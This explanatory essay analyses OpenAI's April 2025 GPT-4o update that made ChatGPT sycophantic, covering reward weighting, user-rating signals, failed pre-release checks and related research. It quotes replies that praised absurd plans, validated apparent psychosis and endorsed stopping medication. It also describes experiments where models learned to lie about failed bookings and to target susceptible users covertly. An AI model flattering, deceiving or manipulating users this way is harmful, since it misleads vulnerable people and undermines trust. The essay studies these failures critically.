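# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as evidence about how hard AI alignment is

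## What happened in April 2025 and why people disagree about it

The American company OpenAI launched its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. In April 2025 the default model was GPT-4o, first released in May 2024. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two published accounts of the events below, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

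On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. It praised hopeless business ideas, went along with delusions and congratulated users who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users complained almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within the week.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the cost of accuracy or of the user's interests. A model can be friendly without being sycophantic, for example by gently telling a student that a proof fails. It would be sycophantic to approve the proof because the student hopes it is right. Sycophancy existed before April 2025 and was not unique to OpenAI. María Victoria Carro, a research director at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN (2025) that "all current models display some degree of sycophantic behavior". The update stood out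 because the flattery was so obvious that ordinary users noticed it within a day or two.

The incident also stood out because OpenAI had already ruled out such behaviour in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Nolan pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (2025) that the version then in force had a passage against sycophancy. OpenAI wrote there that a user who asks for criticism should get "a firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise". People who study AI safety took an interest in what might otherwise have passed for a botched software release because OpenAI had stated how it wanted its model to behave, trained it, and got one that behaved differently.

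### How OpenAI shapes a model's behaviour

A chatbot's manners come from training, not line-by-line programming. Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it only to continue a passage plausibly. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's second and longer account, describes how the company does this.

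The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, and a scoring system rates each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model increasingly produces whatever scores well.

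Each of these scores is a reward signal, and OpenAI combines several. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, and the weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose a model drafts two replies to a bad business plan, one accurate but discouraging and the other pleasing but wrong. The accurate reply scores higher if correctness has a large weight, but enough extra weight on what users like will put the pleasing reply ahead, even though correctness still counts.

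When the scores come from human judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People cannot grade every response that a model writes in training, so developers usually collect a sample of human preferences and train a second model to predict them. The second model then grades the responses. RLHF therefore rewards what people approve of, or what the second model predicts they will approve of, which can differ from what is good for them.

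Developers can also change a model's behavior much more quickly by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. The model processes these instructions as text, along with whatever the user types. Staff can rewrite them in minutes without changing the model's weights.

### From release to rollback

The April update modified an existing model, GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launch. Each involved a new round of post-training and usually combined many small adjustments that engineers had tested separately. Among other changes, the April update altered how OpenAI used feedback from users, how memory worked (the feature that carries details about a user from one conversation to the next) and how recent the training data was. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up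 and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI later held this signal partly responsible for the flattery.

The most detailed outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that the update, known internally as HH, had done well with a trial group of users, and that OpenAI launched it despite the doubts of staff who had tried it by hand and thought it felt off.

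The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to find the change fairly subtle and said little about it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Over the weekend, users filled X and Reddit with screenshots. Some users joked about the model's responses. The writer Tim Urban, who had pasted in chapters of a manuscript for feedback, said he felt like Mark Twain. Others were alarmed, including Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours during its leadership crisis of November 2023. Shear called tuning models to please people dangerous and thought the problem went well beyond OpenAI (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI was watching early usage data and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected.

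Altman publicly admitted the problem that Sunday, writing that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". He was right to blame more than one update, because the version before HH also flattered people. Late that night, about two days after the rollout had finished, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour.

On Monday the 28th OpenAI began a full rollback, replacing the new version of GPT-4o with the previous one. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Staff gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to work out what had gone wrong. On Tuesday the 29th Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would get the old version later that day.

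Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified it as a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it was the version from late March 2025, known internally as GG. Their account is better supported. It draws on interviews with people who worked at OpenAI, fits the company's description of a return to "the previous GPT‑4o version", and explains why OpenAI chose the March version, which had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to give up.

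OpenAI published a short first explanation late on 29 April, as VentureBeat noted in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that, as a result, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a second explanation on 2 May, OpenAI discussed the training and the checks before release, and called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

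### The change to the system prompt

Sunday night's patch changed a few sentences of English in ChatGPT's system prompt. OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the text before and after the change. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the two versions. The old prompt included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." In the new one, OpenAI told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

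For a short while, a faulty system message looked like the whole explanation. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. If the system message were the only cause, changing it would have solved the problem, and we could learn almost nothing about training from the incident.

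McLaughlin's explanation was wrong. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem, according to an update to Willison's post, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt since well before the flattery began. The new wording was a stopgap until the rollback was complete. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, explained why it could hardly have been more than that in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights, and developers cannot simply switch it off with a prompt. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) still quoted McLaughlin's explanation without the correction.

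### What ChatGPT wrote to people

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported one of the milder cases, in which a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". ChatGPT was more enthusiastic about a Reddit user's plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". In the answer, which Willison (2025) reproduced, it called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the user, it also recommended putting $30,000 into the venture.

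Other replies were more troubling. One user wrote that they had stopped their medication and set out on a spiritual awakening, and CNN quoted ChatGPT's response: "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." OpenAI declined to comment on this case when the BBC asked (Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). VentureBeat printed a starker exchange, in which the user had stopped taking medication and left their family because, they said, the family was behind radio signals coming through the walls. A clinician would read that as a description of psychosis. ChatGPT thanked the user for their trust, praised their strength and went on: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

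In another case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT responded with aphorisms praising hunger.

Several of these screenshots came from tests. The user with the eating disorder was feigning it, and the message about radio signals came from an account that regularly criticises AI and had offered it as an example prompt. Such replies could still do harm, because a person in real distress could have typed the same words and the model had nothing else to go on. But people share screenshots because they are outrageous, so a collection of them does not show how often such replies occurred among 500 million weekly users.

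OpenAI's description is better evidence on that point, because the company could see its usage data and had reason to play the matter down. In its second explanation, the company said the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It did not say how often this happened, so the scale of the harm over those few days remains unknown.

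### Alignment difficulty and the two readings

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to do this reliably, especially once the systems surpass the people judging them. Much of the difficulty comes from that last condition. In April 2025, anyone could see that a reply about soggy cereal was nonsense. But if a model writes code or designs drugs at a level its reviewers cannot follow, whoever scores its answers may be unable to tell a pleasing one from a correct one.

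While the update was still live, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, connected the incident to the difficulty of alignment. He told Goldman for *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) that it was concerning that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. He said the root of the issue was that "it's extremely hard to align a model to the precise values you want".

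That claim is about whether developers can train the behaviour they intend with the methods they have. A separate, institutional question is whether they will do what is needed even where they know how, including building the right tests, listening to staff who raise doubts, and holding back a product that has good metrics. Georgetown Law's brief is mostly about this second question. It asks what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before 25 April, who authorised the release and what standard the update had to meet.

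The April incident reflects both how OpenAI was managed and the limits of its training methods, and the two are easy to confuse. If a simple test for sycophancy would have caught the problem and OpenAI had not got round to using one, the incident is evidence about the company and hardly at all about the limits of training. If a more careful company using the same methods would have ended up with the same flattery, or with a subtler kind that the test missed, then the problem lies in the methods, and better management would not be enough to fix it.

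Few people dispute the chronology. They disagree about what it is evidence for.

Optimists about alignment see a failure that was discovered within days of release, had a cause engineers could identify, and was fixed by an ordinary rollback. They expect most alignment failures to follow this pattern, with developers releasing systems in steps and correcting faults as real use exposes them.

Pessimists point out that a leading developer released the model even though it had a written rule against flattery and some of its staff sensed that something was wrong. The version it then rolled back to still flattered people. Since a fault that any user could spot was released, pessimists expect that undetectable faults in systems more capable than their evaluators are even more likely to be.

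## How user ratings pushed the model towards flattery

Optimists count it in their favour that engineers could identify what caused the flattery, so it matters how firmly anyone has established the cause.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

In its second post, OpenAI wrote that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own. The company believed that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, the main score in reinforcement learning, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The new signal based on users' ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

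OpenAI did not explain how the primary signal lost influence, but this could have happened without anyone reducing its weight. The model learns to raise a total of several scores, and adding a new score makes each existing one a smaller share of that total.

The company hedged almost every part of its explanation. It called the explanation an "early assessment", wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published the post one week after the rollout finished, which left little time to retrain several variants of a large model and compare them.

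Later press accounts were firmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November 2025 that teams at OpenAI had examined the components of HH, the April update, and found that the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) likewise wrote that a shift towards one-click user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

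These accounts overlap, since putting too much weight on ratings is one way of weakening everything else. But the number of causes matters. If a single weight was too high, engineers can lower it, and they know what to watch next time. If the flattery appeared only when several harmless-looking changes were combined, testing each change separately could not have predicted it. Testing the combinations is much harder, because ten changes can combine in more than a thousand ways. The newspaper accounts probably have the main cause right, because their sources had had months to investigate. But the other changes could still have contributed, and "the culprit" may oversimplify what the investigation found.

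### Whether the ratings were new to training

OpenAI's posts leave it unclear whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had shaped the model before April. On 29 April OpenAI described them as part of its ordinary method for teaching models to apply the Model Spec. Three days later it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared not to have used the ratings this way before, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

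Both posts can be accurate, because ratings can enter training by more than one route. For example, engineers might pick well-rated conversations for the model to imitate without turning the ratings into a score for reinforcement learning. The April update may have been the first to use ratings as such a score. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how developers train language models, thought OpenAI's use of user feedback was probably indirect (Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). OpenAI did not settle the point in either post.

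Training on users' approval was not new, even if the thumbs signal was. Schechner and colleagues reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that relied heavily on it were not appreciably better at science or reasoning, but people liked them. One person who had worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the effect on daily use was "like a 'wow' bump". Engineers therefore kept using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

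This evidence suggests that OpenAI was already using user ratings in training and relied on them more heavily in the April update. That would help explain why the version before HH also flattered people.

### A worked example

A small change in the weights can have a large effect on what a model writes. OpenAI published no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose training uses only two scores, the primary reward and the user rating, and let w be the weight on the user rating:

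reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user rating

In the earlier example of two replies to a bad business plan, the frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 with users, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the frank reply's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering reply's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering reply has the higher total when w is above 0.375.

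Earning more does not mean that the model will always flatter. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from where it started, so that it does not lose other abilities in the pursuit of reward. With such a penalty, the ideal result of training follows a known formula:

probability of a reply ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The reference probability is how likely the model was to write the reply before this round of training. β sets the strength of the penalty, and when β is small, slight differences in reward have large effects. Suppose β is 0.02 and the model was at first equally likely to write either reply.

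| Weight on user rating (w) | Reward for frank reply | Reward for flattering reply | Probability of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 27% |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 73% |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 95% |

Raising w from 0.30 to 0.45 increases flattery from about 5% to about 95%. Users like flattery as much as before, and the frank reply still has the higher primary score. Flattery increases only because the weight is now large enough to give the flattering reply the higher total.

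The table also suggests how changes that look acceptable one at a time might fail together. If three adjustments each had the same effect as adding 0.05 to w, any one of them alone would raise flattery to 27%, and the model would still usually give the frank reply. With all three, it would flatter 95% of the time.

The jump is so abrupt partly because of the values chosen. If β were 0.2, the same change in w would raise flattery only from 43% to 57%. The initial rate of flattery also matters. A model that initially flattered 1% of the time would reach only about 17% at a weight of 0.45, even with β at 0.02.

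The example also leaves out that a real model can write an enormous number of different replies, that training never quite reaches the ideal result, and that the scores are imperfect. Lambert made an informed guess from outside OpenAI that the company had trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. He thought the reward model had probably been too easy to over-optimise, meaning that the main model learned to give replies that scored well with it without being better.

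Most importantly, the example assumes that users rate flattery above frankness.

### Whether people reward agreement

Researchers had evidence on this well before the incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. A person had picked the better reply in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted people's choices. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. They were also more likely to choose a truthful reply. No single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

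So the preference for agreement was real but modest. Even a modest preference can have a large effect once training optimises for it, and in the worked example a reward difference of 0.06 was enough.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared replies that corrected the user with a reply that convincingly agreed. The test was demanding because they had chosen the agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 they generated. The reward model scored it above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually did better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

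Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects, so human feedback can evidently push a model towards or away from sycophancy. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers sampled several replies from an earlier model and kept the highest-scoring one, two of the three kinds they measured decreased.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false statement. It starts from the formula in the worked example, but its β is the inverse of the one used here. Optimisation makes agreement more common only if replies that agree earn more reward than replies that correct the user. When optimisation is gentle, this depends on the average reward of each group, but when it is strong, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can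 outweigh a lower average. The effect is weakest when the starting model almost never agrees with the falsehood, because training then has few agreeing replies to reinforce.

They checked this with publicly available reward models. For each question that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had the higher average, and more truthful on the others.

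Optimisation therefore helped on most questions. This fits OpenAI's claim that a good primary signal had been limiting sycophancy, and it is evidence against the idea that human feedback must make models flatter users. But an average over all questions can look good even when the answers to a large minority of them get worse.

Thumbs ratings may be a particularly bad source of feedback here, because the person rating the answer also asked the question. If that person believes something false about the subject, the mistake affects which answer they approve of. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on other people's ratings, but they did not test this. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting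 and labeling".

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also records only how the user felt at the time. A user praised for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up today and lose money next year, but the rating will not change. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### What happened when others trained on user reactions

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's update comes from Meta. Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. Meta then used that model, along with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a large version of its language model, Llama.

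Unlike OpenAI, the team published the weight it gave each signal. In all three versions, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while Love had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team tried each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
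| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The version trained with the largest weight on hearts also began saying goodbye, sometimes in every message, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues found that their predictor of hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so it did little to prevent pleasing falsehoods.

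They did not measure sycophancy, and they used heart reactions rather than thumbs-up ratings. Still, their results support two parts of OpenAI's story, that a fairly small weight on users' reactions changed the model's personality and that it did so at the expense of other goals. The effects grew steadily with the weight, without the sudden flip in the worked example. If OpenAI's training behaved similarly, engineers might have seen flattery increase as they raised the weight, had they measured it.

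Other researchers had shown before the incident that training on user ratings could have much worse effects. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, received ratings, and trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

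The researchers set up four situations. In one, users talked to a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, the booking system failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The other two involved advice about risky actions and conversations about politics. The model had gone through safety training and at first behaved well in most of these situations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The same approach produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to about three times as large.

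Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy experiment so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from clues about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, including ones from Sharma and colleagues, showed no difference between this model and the original.

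Attempts to prevent the harm only partly worked. Mixing in conventional safety data did not help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

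These experiments show how training on bad ratings can affect a model, even when very few people give them. They don't measure how often real people reward harmful replies, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward them. The researchers also acknowledged that some of the situations were unrealistic. OpenAI's update flattered people so indiscriminately that many noticed. Users would have shared far fewer screenshots if the model had learned to flatter only the most susceptible 2%.

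### What the ratings did not create

Not all sycophancy comes from human feedback. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a wrong suggestion such as "I think the answer is B."

Every base model already gave weight to such suggestions, and more weight to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. Another kind of sycophancy, giving up an answer when the user objects, appeared later. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model, including versions that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning and had not yet trained on human preferences.

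All these models were small compared with GPT-4o, and changing an answer on a multiple-choice test is not the same as praising a terrible business plan. But the results make it more likely that the April ratings strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had. In the formula, the reference probability of a sycophantic reply was probably well above zero before OpenAI added the new signal. If so, removing the signal would undo the extra flattery but leave the original tendency.

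Developers can also try to counteract the tendency directly. Shapira and colleagues showed that the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy is a penalty on replies that agree with a user's false belief. In the worked example, with w at 0.45, subtracting 0.06 from the flattering reply's reward would return flattery to its original 50%. Agreement is hard to detect, however, because a reply can endorse a belief through omission or framing, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in a full training run.

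### The part played by memory

Unlike the reward signals, memory acts during a conversation. According to Schechner and colleagues, ChatGPT can draw on facts about the user and on the contents or summaries of some earlier conversations, and can mirror the user's tone. This could make sycophancy worse, because a model that already tends to agree with people can do so more convincingly if it has access to their opinions and ambitions.

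OpenAI said only that it had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, and that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Willison, who had been suspicious of the feature, concluded that it might have contributed but was not definitely the cause. Lambert took OpenAI's remark to mean that memory made things worse for some users and changed little for most. He pointed out that this is very hard to test, because OpenAI would have to invent users with histories as varied as those of real users.

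The experiment with the susceptible 2% gives some reason to think memory matters, because the model relied on the kind of personal detail that a memory feature can supply. Williams and colleagues suggested that users' feedback might unintentionally train a model to behave harmfully only towards people who share their profile. Nothing OpenAI reported about the April update shows that this happened.

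### What outsiders still cannot check

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and experiments elsewhere support each of its main steps, but nobody outside the company can confirm that those steps produced this model. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each reward signal, what the primary signal measured, or how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a score. It also did not report how much each change contributed or how often the updated model flattered people compared with the previous version.

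Outsiders cannot verify what OpenAI intended. Lambert wrote that a surprising number of respected people in AI thought the company had made the model more flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the backlash. He disagreed and attributed the flattery to mistakes in training and evaluation. His view fits the published accounts better, since OpenAI had told its models not to be sycophantic, and its engineers could have increased the flattery without meaning to by following ratings and usage figures.

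OpenAI could test how each of three changes (the feedback signal, memory and fresher data) contributed to the flattery by training eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measuring how sycophantic each one was. If flattery rose whenever the feedback signal was present and hardly at all otherwise, the ratings were the main cause. If it rose sharply only when all three changes were present, the combination was the cause. OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison in either of its posts.

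## Why the checks before release did not stop the update

After training produced a model that flattered people, OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. In its second post, OpenAI described four kinds of check that an updated model goes through before launch: offline evaluations, safety evaluations, an A/B test and hands-on testing by staff. According to the published accounts, only the hands-on testers raised concerns about HH, and OpenAI launched it despite those concerns.

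### What each check could detect

Offline evaluations test a model on a fixed set of prompts before release. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. HH's scores, including those for behaviour, "generally looked good".

A test like this measures only what its designers instruct the grader to score. If the grader gives points for warmth but is not instructed to check whether the user deserved the praise, a gushing reply may even score better than a measured one. OpenAI did not publish its grading criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether these tests missed HH's flattery or gave it higher scores. The company conceded only that the tests "weren't broad or deep enough".

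The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but OpenAI had focused them mostly on malicious users, such as someone who wants help building a weapon. The users in the April screenshots had no such intent, and the danger to them came from the model agreeing with them.

OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, which is closer to the case of the user who had stopped taking medication. It did not explain why those tests found no problem. Perhaps the test prompts were requests for advice, while the users in the screenshots announced decisions they had already made. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and for risky new product features.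 It expected users to find HH a fairly subtle change, and did not say whether HH was red teamed.

OpenAI also did not publish HH's safety results. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. HH was one of them, so it presumably passed the safety tests easily.

In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman called it "kind of naive" to assume that a model's personality is separate from its safety, since people already knew that chatbots could talk users into false beliefs. She also acknowledged that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of giving someone specific harmful information.

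In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out among the shortlisted versions. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it each day.

Thumbs ratings were also one of the reward signals in training, so any flattery the model had learned from them would appear as an improvement in the A/B test. Choosing between candidates this way can make the problem worse. If five versions are equally capable and differ only in how much they flatter, and users like flattery, the most flattering version will win the A/B test.

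The remaining check was hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk to each new model, partly to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. Some of them reported that HH "felt" slightly off. They were right, but OpenAI had no settled rule for when testers' unease should outweigh good scores.

Such judgments are also hard to rely on. Lambert wrote that models often seem odd to the people who make them, and that testers can struggle to tell whether they are imagining it. Hullman doubted that people's sense of an appropriate personality stays stable as they learn what models can do. The previous version of GPT-4o already flattered people, so testers who compared it with the update may have noticed only a difference of degree. Lambert also mentioned the criticism that staff at leading laboratories often use carefully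 written prompts or special versions of a model, so their experience differs from an ordinary user's.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B results. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries similarly wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes."

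Lambert found the decision understandable. He estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements, and the scores looked strong. AI researchers make progress by raising benchmark scores, so they tend to trust a number over a hunch, and with so many numbers it is easy to assume that everything important has been measured. He thought OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had improved its tests.

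OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the A/B test. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. He told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside a company that had until then cared mainly about impressive research. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it.

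Lambert, however, had heard from leading figures in training model behaviour that keeping users hooked "isn't remotely on their radar". Both reports may be true, because whether users return each day can influence which version the company releases even if the people who train the model don't care about it.

The published accounts disagree about what the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

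The accounts may be compatible. A discussion on Slack may not count as a formal flag in a test report, and a tester might classify over-the-top validation as a problem with tone. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But if the team responsible for the model's personality had set up a channel about sycophancy in HH before the launch, OpenAI left something important out of its account.

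Neither account is neutral. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake a week after making it, while the employees were speaking seven months later, when everybody knew the objectors had been right. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had several sources for the channel, but their article does not say when the channel was created or quote any of its messages. In OpenAI's account, the people who decided to launch had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease, whereas in the employees' account some of their colleagues had already diagnosed the problem correctly.

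### Why users can prefer a worse model

HH won its A/B test and then provoked a public outcry. Both could happen because the test measured the reactions of everyone who tried the model, while the outcry came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries called OpenAI's "most vocal users". OpenAI has published no evidence that most people disliked HH. The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly and still have been a poor guide to which model was better for them.

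The best evidence that people like sycophantic advice comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a Stanford-led team. It reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

Two of the experiments used four conflicts selected from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Each participant imagined being that person and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, while the other varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written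 it.

In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to be non-sycophantic. Participants in all three experiments answered on seven-point scales, and the table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on those scales.

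| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

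Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and often described it as "objective" or "fair". But the sycophantic replies made them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

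OpenAI's A/B test recorded almost the same results for HH. Users liked its replies better, and more of them came back. The live-chat experiment detected the preference with only 800 people, so an A/B test on many thousands of users could detect a much weaker one. The ratings would not show that the advice had made people behave worse.

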